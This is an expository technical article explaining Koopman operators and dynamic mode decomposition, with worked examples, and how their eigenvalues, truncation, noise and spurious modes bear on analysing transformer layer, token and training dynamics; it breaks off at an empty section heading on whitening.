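# Koopman operators and dynamic mode decomposition as linear descriptions of neural network dynamics

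## What the Koopman operator and dynamic mode decomposition are, and what counts as time in a network

The Koopman operator is a linear rule for how measurements of a system change from one moment to the next, and it exists even when the system itself is nonlinear. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is the standard numerical method for estimating a finite piece of that rule from data. Both come from mechanics and the study of fluids, but researchers have started to apply them to neural networks, which also repeatedly turn one long vector of numbers into another. They hope to get a short list of numbers, the eigenvalues, that describe how fast particular patterns of activity grow, die away or oscillate.

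Koopman (1931) introduced the operator in *Hamiltonian Systems and Transformations in Hilbert Space* for the energy-conserving systems of classical mechanics. Its use on data is much more recent. In their review *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems*, Brunton, Budišić and colleagues (2021) credit Igor Mezić with the decomposition into modes, in 2005, and Peter Schmid with DMD, which he presented to fluid dynamicists in 2008 and published in 2010. Rowley, Mezić and colleagues (2009) connected the two in *Spectral analysis of nonlinear flows*. They computed Koopman modes for a jet of fluid entering a crossflow and pointed out that their computation was identical to Schmid's algorithm.

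### Layers, tokens and training steps

A neural network is a chain of layers, each a simple calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A layer typically multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and passes the result on. The vector between two layers is called a hidden state, and its entries are called activations.

Language models work on text, which a fixed procedure first cuts into tokens: words, or pieces of words. Nearly all of them are transformers, a design that keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. A transformer layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) write the update as

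h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f_ℓ(h(ℓ)),

where ℓ counts the layers and f_ℓ is one of two things: an attention step, which brings in information from other token positions, or a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. For a sense of scale, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model with 32 layers. The stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and two recordings per layer give 64 successive vectors for each passage of text.

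Training sets the network's weights. It starts from random values and repeats a training step many thousands of times. Each step runs the network on a random batch of examples, calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. A number called the learning rate controls the size of the move.

There are at least two vectors to track, the hidden state and the weights, and more than one way to define time. The mathematics below assumes that we have already chosen a vector and a definition of time.

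### The operator, its eigenvalues and its modes

Write x for the state of a system and F for the map that carries it one step forward, so that the next state is F(x). An observable g is any function of the state that returns a number: a single activation, the square of that activation, the logarithm of the state's length. The Koopman operator K turns one observable into another:

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

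In words, Kg evaluated on today's state gives the value g will have tomorrow. In *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator*, Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley (2014) stress that K maps functions to functions and not states to states, and the linearity depends on this. Take two observables g and h and two constants a and b. Then

K(ag + bh)(x) = a g(F(x)) + b h(F(x)) = a (Kg)(x) + b (Kh)(x).

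That line holds even when F is nonlinear, because the addition is between functions and F only determines the point at which they are evaluated.

The Koopman operator K is linear, but the Koopman framework replaces a finite-dimensional state space with an infinite-dimensional space of functions, as Brunton and colleagues note in their review. For example, let F square a number, F(x) = x², and start from the observable x. Applying K repeatedly gives x², x⁴, x⁸ and so on, without ever repeating an earlier observable, so a matrix for K on these observables would need infinitely many rows.

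A better choice of observable can sometimes avoid the problem. For positive x, the observable log x becomes log(x²) = 2 log x after one step. It therefore spans an invariant subspace, a set of observables that the Koopman operator maps into itself, and on that subspace the operator simply multiplies by 2. This makes log x a Koopman eigenfunction, which is an observable φ that satisfies φ(F(x)) = λφ(x) for some constant λ, called its eigenvalue. After k steps, the value of φ is λᵏφ(x).

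Modes come in when one wants the state back. Suppose a set of eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, … is rich enough that every coordinate of the state is a weighted sum of them. Collect the weights that belong to φⱼ into a vector vⱼ. Then the state after k steps is

xₖ = λ₁ᵏφ₁(x₀)v₁ + λ₂ᵏφ₂(x₀)v₂ + …

and vⱼ is the mode that goes with λⱼ. The three objects answer different questions. In a network the mode is a direction with one entry per activation, so it tells which activations take part in a pattern. The eigenfunction measures how much of the pattern a given starting state contains, and the eigenvalue gives the pattern's fate over time.

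An eigenvalue may be a complex number, λ = r(cos θ + i sin θ). The modulus r is the factor by which the pattern's size changes at each step, so the pattern grows if r is above 1, shrinks if r is below 1, and persists if r equals 1. The angle θ is how far the pattern turns per step. For example, a pattern whose eigenvalue has modulus 0.95 and angle 30° completes a cycle in twelve steps, by which time it has shrunk to about 54% of its original size. For real-valued data, non-real eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, with the same modulus and opposite angles. A negative real eigenvalue means that the pattern flips sign at every step. Sampling limits which rotations can be distinguished, since a pattern that turns by 350° per step gives the same data as one that turns by 10° the other way. In a fluid experiment, one can sample the flow more often to tell them apart, but there is little to sample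 between two layers of a network.

### A lift that is exact

For most nonlinear systems nobody can write down a finite invariant subspace that contains the state. A family of examples in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, by Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), is an exception. One member of it has two state variables:

next x₁ = 0.9 x₁
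next x₂ = 0.5 x₂ + 0.2 x₁²

The square makes it nonlinear. Now add the square to the list of observables, so that there are three: x₁, x₂ and x₁². The successor of x₁² is (0.9 x₁)² = 0.81 x₁², again a multiple of something on the list. The list is closed, and one matrix advances it exactly:

```
next x₁         0.9   0     0        x₁
next x₂    =    0     0.5   0.2   ·  x₂
next x₁²        0     0     0.81     x₁²
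```

The matrix has only zeros below the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries: 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. The eigenfunctions come from the left eigenvectors, the row vectors that the matrix only rescales. For 0.9 and 0.81 they are x₁ and x₁². For 0.5, the eigenfunction has the form x₂ − c x₁². One step later it becomes 0.5 x₂ + (0.2 − 0.81c) x₁². This must equal half the original, so 0.2 − 0.81c = −0.5c, which gives c = 0.2/0.31, or about 0.645.

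One can check it by hand. From the state (1, 1) the system goes to (0.9, 0.7) and then to (0.81, 0.512). The eigenfunction takes the values 0.355, 0.177 and 0.089, halving each time, though x₂ itself does nothing so regular. Turning the formula around gives x₂ at any later step without simulating the steps between:

x₂ after k steps = 0.355 · 0.5ᵏ + 0.645 · 0.81ᵏ.

The state has two coordinates but three modes, and the modes for 0.5 and 0.81 both point along x₂. The variable x₂ therefore decays at two rates at once, which no 2 by 2 matrix acting on (x₁, x₂) can reproduce, because x₁ needs one of the matrix's two eigenvalues. The eigenvalue 0.81 is 0.9², and Brunton and colleagues show that the product of two eigenfunctions is in general also an eigenfunction, with the product of their eigenvalues. So even this small system has infinitely many eigenfunctions, and the matrix includes only the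 three needed to recover the state.

A small change breaks the example. If the successor of x₁ becomes 0.9 x₁ + 0.1 x₂, then the successor of x₁² contains x₁x₂ and x₂², the successor of x₂² contains x₁⁴, and the list of functions needed grows without end. The 2015 paper by Brunton and colleagues argues that a system with several separate fixed points (states that F leaves where they are) has no finite invariant subspace that includes the state variables, since a linear system has either one fixed point or a continuum of them. The paper advises using truncated linear models of such systems "with care". When the chosen span is not invariant, the usual remedy, restated in *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (2026), is projection, which replaces each function that has left the span with a substitute from inside it.

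### Dynamic mode decomposition, step by step

For a network, DMD fits the matrix to recordings instead of deriving it from formulas. The data are pairs of snapshots, each a state and the state one step later. DMD finds the matrix A that best maps the first state in each pair to the second, in the least-squares sense, and then computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of A. For a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, A would have nearly 17 million entries, so the algorithm avoids building it. The version in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Tu, Rowley and colleagues, 2013), with the truncation usually added in practice, runs as follows.

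1. Put the first members of the pairs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and their successors, in the same order, as the columns of Y. The matrix sought is then A = YX⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are orthogonal directions in state space, the diagonal matrix Σ holds their strengths in descending order, and V describes how each direction varies from snapshot to snapshot. Keep only the leading r directions. The number r is the truncation rank.
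3. Form the small matrix Ã = UᵀYVΣ⁻¹, with r rows and r columns. It is A as seen from inside the r directions.
4. Find the eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors w of Ã.
5. Carry each eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue back to the full space: the mode is (1/λ) YVΣ⁻¹w.

Expanding the first snapshot in the modes then gives each one a starting amplitude, and multiplying by powers of λ gives a forecast.

Tu and colleagues defined the method on pairs of snapshots, whereas earlier versions had assumed one unbroken sequence. Researchers can therefore pool recordings from many inputs to a network. Tu and colleagues also showed that if the columns of X are linearly independent, some matrix A satisfies AX = Y exactly, whatever process produced Y. With 64 snapshots in 4,096 dimensions, the columns are almost always independent, so a perfect fit on such data is no evidence that the dynamics are linear.

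The two-variable system is a small example of the same thing. Its first three states from (1, 1) make two snapshot pairs, and DMD fits them perfectly with a matrix whose rows are (0.9, 0) and (0.11, 0.59). The eigenvalues are 0.9, which is correct, and 0.59, which lies between the two rates at which parts of x₂ actually decay, 0.5 and 0.81. The second is a mild case of a spurious mode, a mode that the fit produces but the dynamics don't have. One step past the data, the forecast for x₂ is still good, at 0.391 against a true value of 0.387, but ten steps from the start it is 0.127 against 0.079.

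### Three extensions

Extended DMD (EDMD), from Williams and colleagues, runs the same regression on a dictionary, a finite list of observables chosen beforehand, instead of the raw state. With the dictionary (x₁, x₂, x₁²), four successive states of the example are enough to recover the 3 by 3 matrix exactly, but someone had to know to include x₁². In *Deep Learning Enhanced Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, Alford-Lago, Curtis and colleagues (2021) make explicit the tacit assumption that the span of the dictionary is invariant, or nearly so. They expect little insight from the method where this assumption fails.

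Delay coordinates remove the need to guess which observables to use. The observables are instead several successive states, or several successive values of one measurement, stacked into a longer vector. For example, if only x₂ is recorded, it still obeys x₂(k+2) = 1.31 x₂(k+1) − 0.405 x₂(k), because it is a sum of two decaying terms. A fit to pairs of consecutive values therefore returns both eigenvalues, 0.5 and 0.81. The general justification is a theorem of Floris Takens, which Kamb, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) review in *Time-Delay Observables for Koopman*. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 delayed values of a single measurement are enough to reconstruct the motion of an n-dimensional state. The theorem does not guarantee that the motion is linear in the delay coordinates.

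DMD with control handles systems that something outside keeps pushing. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, fit

next x = Ax + Bu,

where u is the recorded input, and obtain A and B together from one regression on the stacked states and inputs. One of their motivating cases is the spread of a disease during a vaccination campaign, where ordinary DMD would mix the effect of the vaccine into the apparent behaviour of the disease. In the running example, treat x₂ as the whole state and x₁² as an outside input. Plain DMD on the three values 1, 0.7 and 0.512 gives a decay factor of about 0.71. With the input included, the regression returns the correct 0.5, and 0.2 for the strength of the push.

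### Principal components and non-normal matrices

Step 2 of the algorithm is nearly principal component analysis (PCA). If the mean is first subtracted from the data, the leading singular directions are the principal components, the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most. PCA is the most common way to visualize high-dimensional activity, and Fernando and Guitchounts used it to plot the path of the residual stream in two dimensions. PCA ignores time, so shuffling the snapshots leaves the components unchanged, whereas DMD changes when states are no longer paired with their true successors. DMD modes are combinations of the singular directions, chosen so that each has one rate and one frequency. PCA is therefore the natural baseline for DMD, because if the components alone predict as well as the modes do, modeling the dynamics has added nothing.

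Even when every eigenvalue of a matrix lies inside the unit circle, a vector can grow for several steps before it decays. This cannot happen if the matrix is normal, meaning that it has a full orthogonal set of eigenvectors, because each step then makes every vector shorter. The matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.8) is not normal. Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.8, but the vector (0, 1) grows more than thirteenfold over six steps before it starts to shrink. The two eigenvectors are only about one degree apart, so a short vector can be the difference of two very long vectors along them, which no longer cancel once they have decayed at different speeds. For this reason, Kim and colleagues report the condition number of the eigenvectors alongside the eigenvalues. It is 1 when the eigenvectors are orthogonal and large when some are nearly parallel.

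### Three kinds of time

The theory above assumes that one fixed map F is applied repeatedly to a state that contains everything needed to compute the next state. A recurrent network with no incoming data meets these conditions. The networks in use today do not, and Fernando and Guitchounts concede that transformers have no inherent dynamics in time. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a time step, and each of the three usual choices fits the theory imperfectly in a different way.

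When **depth** counts as time, the state is the hidden state and each step is one layer. Every layer has its own weights, so the map changes at each step, from F₁ to F₂ to F₃. One response is to fit a single operator to all the transitions, which assumes that the layers do similar work. Kim and colleagues instead fit a separate operator to each layer, using snapshot pairs from many different inputs. This is sound as regression, but it changes what the eigenvalues mean. The square of an eigenvalue describes two passes through the same layer, which never happen, and the eigenvalues of a stack of layers are not generally the products of the individual layers' eigenvalues. Each layer's eigenvalues therefore describe only a local tendency to stretch or shrink. In older designs, the layers also differ in width, and a map between spaces of different sizes has no eigenvalues until one chooses a common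 space. In a transformer, the width is constant, but attention draws on the other token positions, so the vector at one position is only part of the state.

**Tokens.** Here one fixes a layer and follows its hidden state from one token position to the next. An advantage is that the weights are now the same at every step. But each token brings new input, and a fit that ignores it will attribute changes caused by the text to the network's internal dynamics. DMD with control is the obvious candidate for handling this input, with the embedding of the incoming token (the vector that represents it) as u. Separating input from internal dynamics is harder when the model writes the text itself, since each new token then depends on the model's own previous output, usually with some randomness in the choice. The hidden state at a given layer also does not feed directly into the hidden state at the same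 layer one position later. It affects later positions only through higher layers or through the choice of the next token, so a matrix fitted between the two states describes a regularity in the recordings rather than a mechanism. Since attention can reach back to any earlier token, one position is again an incomplete state, and delay coordinates only partly fix that.

**During training**, the state is the set of weights, or some summary of them, and each time step is one training step. Because batches are random, the same weights can have different successors. Williams and colleagues show that for random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one, their method approximates an operator that advances the expected value of an observable. A changing learning rate is a more serious problem, because it can change the eigenvalues even when the error surface stays the same.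 Near the bottom of a simple bowl-shaped error surface with curvature c, each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate. With c = 1 and η = 0.1, the eigenvalue is 0.9. Halving the learning rate, as training schedules routinely do, changes it to 0.95. Many training algorithms also keep running averages of past steps, which are also part of the state. Even a small network has far more weights than there are stored snapshots, so here too a linear model can fit the snapshots exactly even if the dynamics are not linear.

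## Choosing observables, truncating rank and detecting spurious modes

DMD returns eigenvalues and modes for any data, including data with no dynamics in them. Whether the output describes the network depends on the choice of observables and truncation rank, and the quality of the fit is a poor indicator of whether either choice is bad.

### What a dictionary has to do

A dictionary must be rich enough to express the behaviour of interest, which may be the whole state or only the network's output, and its span must be invariant or nearly so. These requirements can conflict, because the Koopman operator may map a function added for richness outside the span. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, treat invariance as the substantive condition on a dictionary for language models.

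Invariance alone is trivial to achieve. A constant function has the same value at every state, so the Koopman operator maps it to itself, with eigenvalue 1 and zero error, for any system. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, point out that this solution is useless because it contains no information about the system. Almost constant functions can also give small errors while containing little information. Take g = 1 + 0.01h, where h has mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the next value of h is unrelated to the present one. Predicting that g will not change gives an error of only about 1.4% of g's size, though the prediction contains no information about the next value of h. A dictionary of such functions gives an operator close to the identity and almost no error.

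The same mistake is easy to make with residual streams. A layer adds its output to the running vector, so the identity matrix fits well wherever that output is small compared with the vector. It is better to compare the error with the size of the change, as Kim and colleagues do by dividing the fit error by the distance between successive states. A model that predicts no change scores about 1 on this ratio, however small its percentage error.

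Outside inputs make invariance harder to achieve, because an exact linear model then needs one subspace that is invariant for every input value (*On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems*). If we add an input u to the update of x₁ in the previous section's two-variable example, the next x₁ is 0.9x₁ + u, and the next x₁² is 0.81x₁² + 1.8x₁u + u². The product x₁u is not among the observables, and DMD with control cannot represent it because the method adds the input as a separate linear term. An incoming token whose effect depends on the current hidden state would cause the same problem.

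### How the usual dictionaries fail

Ordinary DMD uses the raw state as its dictionary. The span of the coordinates is invariant only if the map is linear, up to a constant shift. Colbrook (2024), in *Another look at Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, notes that models built this way can describe periodic motion and motion that combines several unrelated frequencies, but generally fail on more strongly nonlinear behaviour.

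For delay coordinates, Kamb and colleagues prove that if the system's behaviour is a sum of N modes, N combinations of the delayed values, obtained by singular value decomposition, encode the dynamics exactly. They know of no other family of observables with a similar guarantee. But truncating in a basis fixed in advance generally works poorly, and even the combinations derived from the data can fail when two eigenvalues are nearly equal and the delay window is short. Using delays also reduces the number of samples. Stacking each run of eight successive states from the 64 that Fernando and Guitchounts recorded per text leaves 57 vectors, each with 32,768 entries.

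Random features are functions such as the cosine of a random projection of the state. They are easy to produce in large numbers, but a generic finite selection does not span an invariant subspace, and Kamb and colleagues warn that a large one is prone to overfitting. *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning* (Colbrook, Drmač and Horning, 2025) explains that as the dictionary of features grows, the projected operator converges to the true one on each fixed observable, but not uniformly over all observables. Its eigenvalues therefore need not converge, and spurious ones can persist however large the dictionary becomes. The usual assumption that a nontrivial finite-dimensional invariant subspace exists can also be wrong. *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke, 2022) gives the example of mixing systems, whose states gradually become statistically independent of where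 they started.

The remaining option is to train a neural network, called an encoder, to produce observables that evolve linearly. If the training objective penalizes squared prediction error in the encoder's own outputs, it can reward a trivial solution, because shrinking all the outputs tenfold cuts the penalty a hundredfold without making the predictions any better. Requiring a second network to reconstruct the state from the outputs prevents total collapse, but not partial collapse. In *Information Shapes Koopman Representation*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that learned representations of this kind often suffer from instability and mode collapse. They attribute the collapse to too much emphasis on predictability, which leads the encoder to put its variance into the few directions that persist longest and lose the others. They add a term to the objective that measures how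 evenly the variance is spread, from zero when it all lies along one direction to a maximum when every direction has an equal share. They report better performance than existing Koopman learning methods on a range of dynamical systems.

### Finite linear models and several fixed points

A finite-dimensional linear system can have a single fixed point or, as Liu and colleagues point out, a whole subspace of them, such as a line. Brunton and colleagues considered only the first case when they concluded that no finite set of observables can span an invariant subspace containing the state of a system with several isolated fixed points. In the second case, the states of the nonlinear system may occupy only a curved surface inside the larger linear space, and that surface could cross the line of fixed points at just a few places.

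Arathoon and Kvalheim (2023), in *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria*, built such a surface. They start from a linear system in continuous time with three variables:

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = x,  dz/dt = 0.

Every point on the z axis is fixed. Whole trajectories of this system can be joined into a surface that consists of three quarters of the plane z = 0, three quarters of the plane z = 1, and a curved strip that connects the two without touching the axis. The surface therefore contains only two fixed points, one at z = 0 and one at z = 1. Since it is a bent copy of a plane, flattening it gives a nonlinear system in two variables with two isolated fixed points. The functions x + y, x − y and z are smooth eigenfunctions on the surface. With suitable coordinates on the surface, a further lift into 20 dimensions, using polynomials of up to third degree,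 brings the state itself into the invariant subspace. The construction extends to any finite number of fixed points in any state space of two or more dimensions, so the strong form of the claim is false.

A weaker form holds for many systems of practical interest. Liu and colleagues consider limit sets, the sets of states that trajectories approach in the long run, such as fixed points and cycles. Their theorem, for continuous-time flows on a connected region, assumes that every trajectory stays within a compact part of the region, that there are at most countably many limit sets, and that the map from states to linear coordinates is continuous. Under these conditions, the map sends all the limit sets to the same set, so the linear model cannot distinguish them if there is more than one.

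The topological reason is that, in a linear system, the starting states that lead to any given limit set form a closed set. A continuous map into such a system would therefore divide the original region into countably many closed pieces that do not overlap. A connected path cannot be divided that way unless there is only one piece. This argument does not apply to Arathoon and Kvalheim's counterexample because some of its trajectories go to infinity. They also note that a system has no smooth linear embedding if it has two or more fixed points that attract all nearby states, or if a trajectory leads from one fixed point to another.

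Liu and colleagues give the example dx/dt = x − x³, which settles at 1 or −1 depending on the sign of the starting value. The observable 1/x² − 1 decays at a constant rate, so it is an eigenfunction on each side of zero. But it equals 0 at both 1 and −1, so it does not show which one the system is approaching, and it is infinite at x = 0, the unstable fixed point between them.

They also prove a version for observables learned from data. If the time step is short enough and there are enough samples, no continuous candidate that separates two limit sets can fit perfectly, but constant functions always do. Training an encoder towards zero error on such a system therefore pushes it to erase the distinction between limit sets, which one would want it to keep. Williams and colleagues had earlier suggested fitting a separate model for each fixed point's basin of attraction, the set of states that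 end up at that point, and the theorem supports this advice.

When depth is treated as time, the theorem has little direct relevance, because it concerns long-run behavior and a 32-layer network stops after 32 steps. Training is closer to the theorem's setting. If runs from different initial weights settle at separate isolated minima, a single continuous linear model of all the runs cannot distinguish the minima, at least to the extent that continuous time approximates small training steps well. If the minima form connected valleys, there are uncountably many and the theorem does not apply.

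### How truncation can create growth

Rank truncation introduces errors even when the dynamics are exactly linear. Suppose Y = AX for some true matrix A, and keep the r leading singular directions of X as the columns of U. The singular value decomposition gives XV = UΣ for the kept part, so the small matrix that DMD computes is

Ã = UᵀYVΣ⁻¹ = UᵀAXVΣ⁻¹ = UᵀAU.

(For complex data, the transpose becomes the conjugate transpose, and the product is written U*AU in the literature.) DMD therefore returns a compressed version of A, which describes how A acts on the kept directions after removing any component outside their span. Its eigenvalues are guaranteed to be eigenvalues of A only if A maps that span into itself. The singular directions are the ones with the most variance, which gives no reason to expect that A maps their span into itself.

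Take the matrix A with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.5), whose eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, so every trajectory eventually decays. Suppose that the leading direction of the data is u = (10, 1)/√101. Then Au = (14, 0.5)/√101, and the rank-one model has the single eigenvalue

uᵀAu = (140 + 0.5)/101 ≈ 1.39.

The rank-one fit predicts growth of 39% per step, although both true eigenvalues are below 1. Because A is non-normal, a state that starts at u first grows to about 1.5 times its original length after two steps. After ten steps it has shrunk to 0.78 times that length, while the forecast has grown to 27 times. This error cannot occur when A is normal, because the eigenvalues of UᵀAU then lie inside the smallest convex region that contains the eigenvalues of A. If the true system decays, the fit therefore decays too.

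The usual variance criterion would not help. If the discarded direction, w = (−1, 10)/√101, has 1% of the variance of the kept direction, the rank-one model still retains 99% of the total variance.

The mode residual does detect the problem. The candidate eigenfunction is g(x) = uᵀx, the amount of u in the state, and its value one step later is

g(Ax) = 1.39 uᵀx + 4.91 wᵀx.

If 1.39 were a true eigenvalue with this eigenfunction, the second term would be absent. Because wᵀx has 1% of the variance, it is typically a tenth the size of uᵀx, so the relative residual is about 0.49. Kim and colleagues discard modes whose residual exceeds 0.1, so they would discard this one.

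A DMD algorithm in the 2025 guide by Colbrook and colleagues reports a different residual, the distance between Au and 1.39u. Here that distance is only 0.089, which would pass the same threshold. It measures what A does to a state made purely of the mode, whereas the mode residual measures whether the amount of the mode in actual states evolves as the eigenvalue implies. The two can differ greatly in a non-normal system, because a small component in a discarded direction can feed strongly into a kept one.

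### Perfect fits to shuffled data

With few snapshots in many dimensions, the danger is the opposite: the model fits everything. The exact fit that Tu and colleagues described takes one line to derive. When the columns of X are independent, X⁺X is the identity, so the DMD matrix A = YX⁺ satisfies

AX = YX⁺X = Y.

This holds for any Y. We could shuffle the successors or replace them with another network's activations, and some matrix would still map every column of X exactly to its assigned column of Y.

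The eigenvalues of such a fit can look meaningful even when the data are noise. Suppose we treat 64 vectors of independent random numbers in 4,096 dimensions, the size of the residual-stream recordings of Llama 3.1 8B, as a trajectory. DMD at full rank fits all 63 transitions perfectly and returns 63 nonzero eigenvalues. Their product equals, up to sign, the coefficient of the first vector in the best approximation of the last vector by the first 63. This coefficient is typically about 0.01, so the geometric mean of the eigenvalues' magnitudes is about 0.93, the 63rd root of 0.01. Pure noise therefore yields dozens of apparently slow, oscillating modes near the unit circle. Any statistic that counts such eigenvalues, such as the near-unit mass of Kim and colleagues, needs a comparison with data that have no dynamics. However, Kim and colleagues pool snapshots from many inputs, while this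 calculation applies to a single sequence.

A shuffle control provides that comparison. The analyst keeps the recorded states, randomly reassigns their successors, refits the model, and repeats this many times. The analyst then compares the error on held-out pairs, or whatever number the study uses, such as a count of slow modes, between the true and shuffled orders. The error on the fitted data can't be used because it is zero with or without shuffling. If the true order gives about the same value as the shuffled ones, the number reflects where the states lie rather than how one follows another.

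Neighbouring states on one trajectory are often nearly identical, so splitting the snapshots at random puts near-copies of the test data into the fitting data. Holding out whole texts or whole training runs is safer. The baselines should include a prediction that nothing changes and a model built on principal components.

### Noise and the choice of rank

Least squares treats the first member of each pair as exact. When it contains measurement noise, the fit underestimates how well the pattern persists. In one dimension, if the true factor is a, the signal has variance S, and independent noise of variance N affects each recorded value, then with plenty of data the fitted factor approaches

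a · S/(S + N).

When the noise has a tenth of the signal's variance, a pattern that persists forever (a = 1) appears to have an eigenvalue of 0.91. The fitted model then predicts that 15% of the pattern remains after twenty steps, when all of it does. Collecting more pairs does not reduce this bias. If only the second member of each pair were noisy, the noise would average out.

Measurement noise matters less for hidden states than for fluids, because activations are computed rather than read from a sensor. It matters more when the state is itself an estimate, such as a training loss measured on one random batch. Kamb and colleagues mention less biased alternatives to plain regression, including optimized DMD, which fits a sum of exponentials to the whole sequence at once.

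Noise is also a reason to truncate, because the method divides by the singular values, and dividing by a very small one magnifies any error in it. The simplest rule, which addresses only rounding error, keeps every singular value larger than the leading one times a tolerance. The 2025 guide sets this tolerance at a multiple of the computer's rounding unit. In double precision with 4,096 dimensions, the cutoff is around 10⁻¹² of the leading value. Language models often run in 16-bit formats, which are accurate to only two or three digits, so the cutoff for their activations is far higher. For data with noise beyond rounding error, Kamb and colleagues point to a threshold derived by Gavish and Donoho. One can also choose the rank that best predicts held-out pairs.

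Colbrook, Drmač and Horning recommend scaling the snapshots to equal length, keeping the largest subspace that rounding error permits, and then discarding individual modes with large residuals. They call the use of every computed mode "a common mistake" in published work. In their demonstration on simulated data from a linearized fluid flow, the rounding rule keeps 26 directions. Of the 26 resulting modes, seven have residuals below 10⁻⁵ and only three have residuals below 10⁻⁶. The residual here is the distance between Az and λz for a mode z, which differs from the mode residual used above to detect the false growth. But this example's linear system has known eigenvalues, so they could check the computed ones directly.

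Another common precaution is to repeat the fit at several ranks and check which eigenvalues stay the same. Colbrook and colleagues (2022) call this a heuristic. An eigenvalue that changes with the rank is suspect, but one that doesn't change may only reflect a direction that every rank omitted.

### What residual DMD certifies

The 2022 paper presents a more principled filter, residual DMD, which Colbrook and Townsend had introduced a year earlier. For a candidate eigenvalue λ and eigenfunction g, it computes the mode residual

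res(λ, g)² = Σ |g(yₘ) − λg(xₘ)|² / Σ |g(xₘ)|²,

where the sums run over the snapshot pairs (xₘ, yₘ), with weights if some regions of the state space are sampled more densely than others. The procedure is short:

1. Run EDMD with a fixed dictionary to get candidate pairs (λ, g).
2. Evaluate the residual of each pair.
3. Discard those with a residual above a chosen tolerance ε.

EDMD uses only the average products of the observables at x with one another and with the observables at y. Computing the residual also requires the average products of the observables at y with one another. This extra matrix lets the residual account for the full successor of g, including any part outside the dictionary's span, which EDMD discards when it projects the successor back onto that span. The 2022 paper contrasts this residual with those computed from the DMD matrix alone, which cannot bound errors in the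 Koopman spectrum.

If the sample averages converge as the number of snapshots grows, every eigenvalue that passes the filter is guaranteed in the limit to lie in the ε-pseudospectrum of the Koopman operator. This is the set of numbers that are eigenvalues of the operator or could become eigenvalues if it were perturbed by at most ε. Such a number is within ε of the true spectrum if the operator is normal, but can be much farther away if it is not. In the example with the false eigenvalue of 1.39, reducing the variance of the discarded direction from 1% to 0.01% of the kept direction's variance lowers the residual to 0.049, which passes a threshold of 0.1. Both the false eigenvalue and the nearest true one, 0.9, are unchanged.

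The residual also indicates how long a forecast will stay accurate. *Beyond expectations* (2023) states that if the residual is at most ε, then after n steps the candidate eigenfunction differs from λⁿ times its initial value by an amount of order nε. With a tolerance of 0.1, the forecast is therefore usable for roughly ten steps, fewer than the number of layers in many language models. This estimate assumes that the dynamics don't amplify errors along the way. When they do, as in the non-normal example, the forecast can fail much sooner.

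Drmač (2026), in *On residual bounds of the EDMD solution to the eigenvalue problem*, examines what such a forecast predicts. The computed eigenvalues and eigenfunctions are exact for an altered operator, and the alteration is small if all the residuals are small. But the altered operator is in general not the Koopman operator of the original system, so its predictions need not correspond to any real trajectory. Drmač shows that the forecast equals the values of the observable along a pseudo-trajectory, a path that makes a small error at each step. He then uses shadowing theory, which gives conditions under which a true trajectory stays close to such a path. When these conditions hold, the forecast is accurate for a true trajectory, though that trajectory may start from a slightly different state.

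The filter can only remove candidates, so it cannot recover a genuine eigenvalue that EDMD misses. This failure is known as spectral invisibility. The 2022 paper therefore adds a second algorithm, which finds the function in the dictionary's span with the smallest residual for each point on a grid of complex numbers. As the dictionary and the grid grow, this converges to the part of the pseudospectrum that approximate eigenfunctions can reveal. *ResKoopNet* (2025) instead trains a neural network to choose a dictionary with small residuals. Any method of that kind needs protection against the trivial solution, a constant function, which is a true eigenfunction and has a residual of exactly zero. Residual DMD certifies it too.

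*Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (2025) reports that parts of the spectrum can influence a finite approximation even when their eigenfunctions lie outside the chosen space of observables. Whether an eigenvalue is considered spurious can therefore depend on which function space its eigenfunction must belong to.

For networks, the most serious limitation is the number of snapshots. When the rank equals the number of snapshot pairs, the fitted matrix reproduces every successor exactly, so each eigenfunction satisfies g(yₘ) = λg(xₘ) on the data and every residual is zero, even for the 64 random vectors. Kernel methods, which work with very large dictionaries implicitly, set the rank equal to the number of snapshots by construction, so they have this problem. To avoid it, the 2022 paper uses one set of snapshots to select the observables and a second set to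 compute the residuals. The second set is easy to get for a language model by running more text, but for training dynamics it may require another training run.

Colbrook's 2024 paper offers an alternative, the dual residual, that doesn't require a second data set. For ordinary DMD, this is the distance between the mode multiplied by the fitted matrix and the mode multiplied by its eigenvalue. It does not vanish when the fit is exact. On the random vectors it is about a third for a typical mode, so a threshold of 0.1 rejects such modes. But it was only 0.089 for the false growth rate of 1.39, which would pass that threshold, so it cannot fully replace new data.

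The snapshot pairs must all come from one fixed map. If one pools transitions from different layers, a large residual may mean that the layers differ, and a small one describes their average behaviour over the pooled data. Fitting each layer separately avoids this, but each residual then supports conclusions about that layer alone.

### What whitening changes

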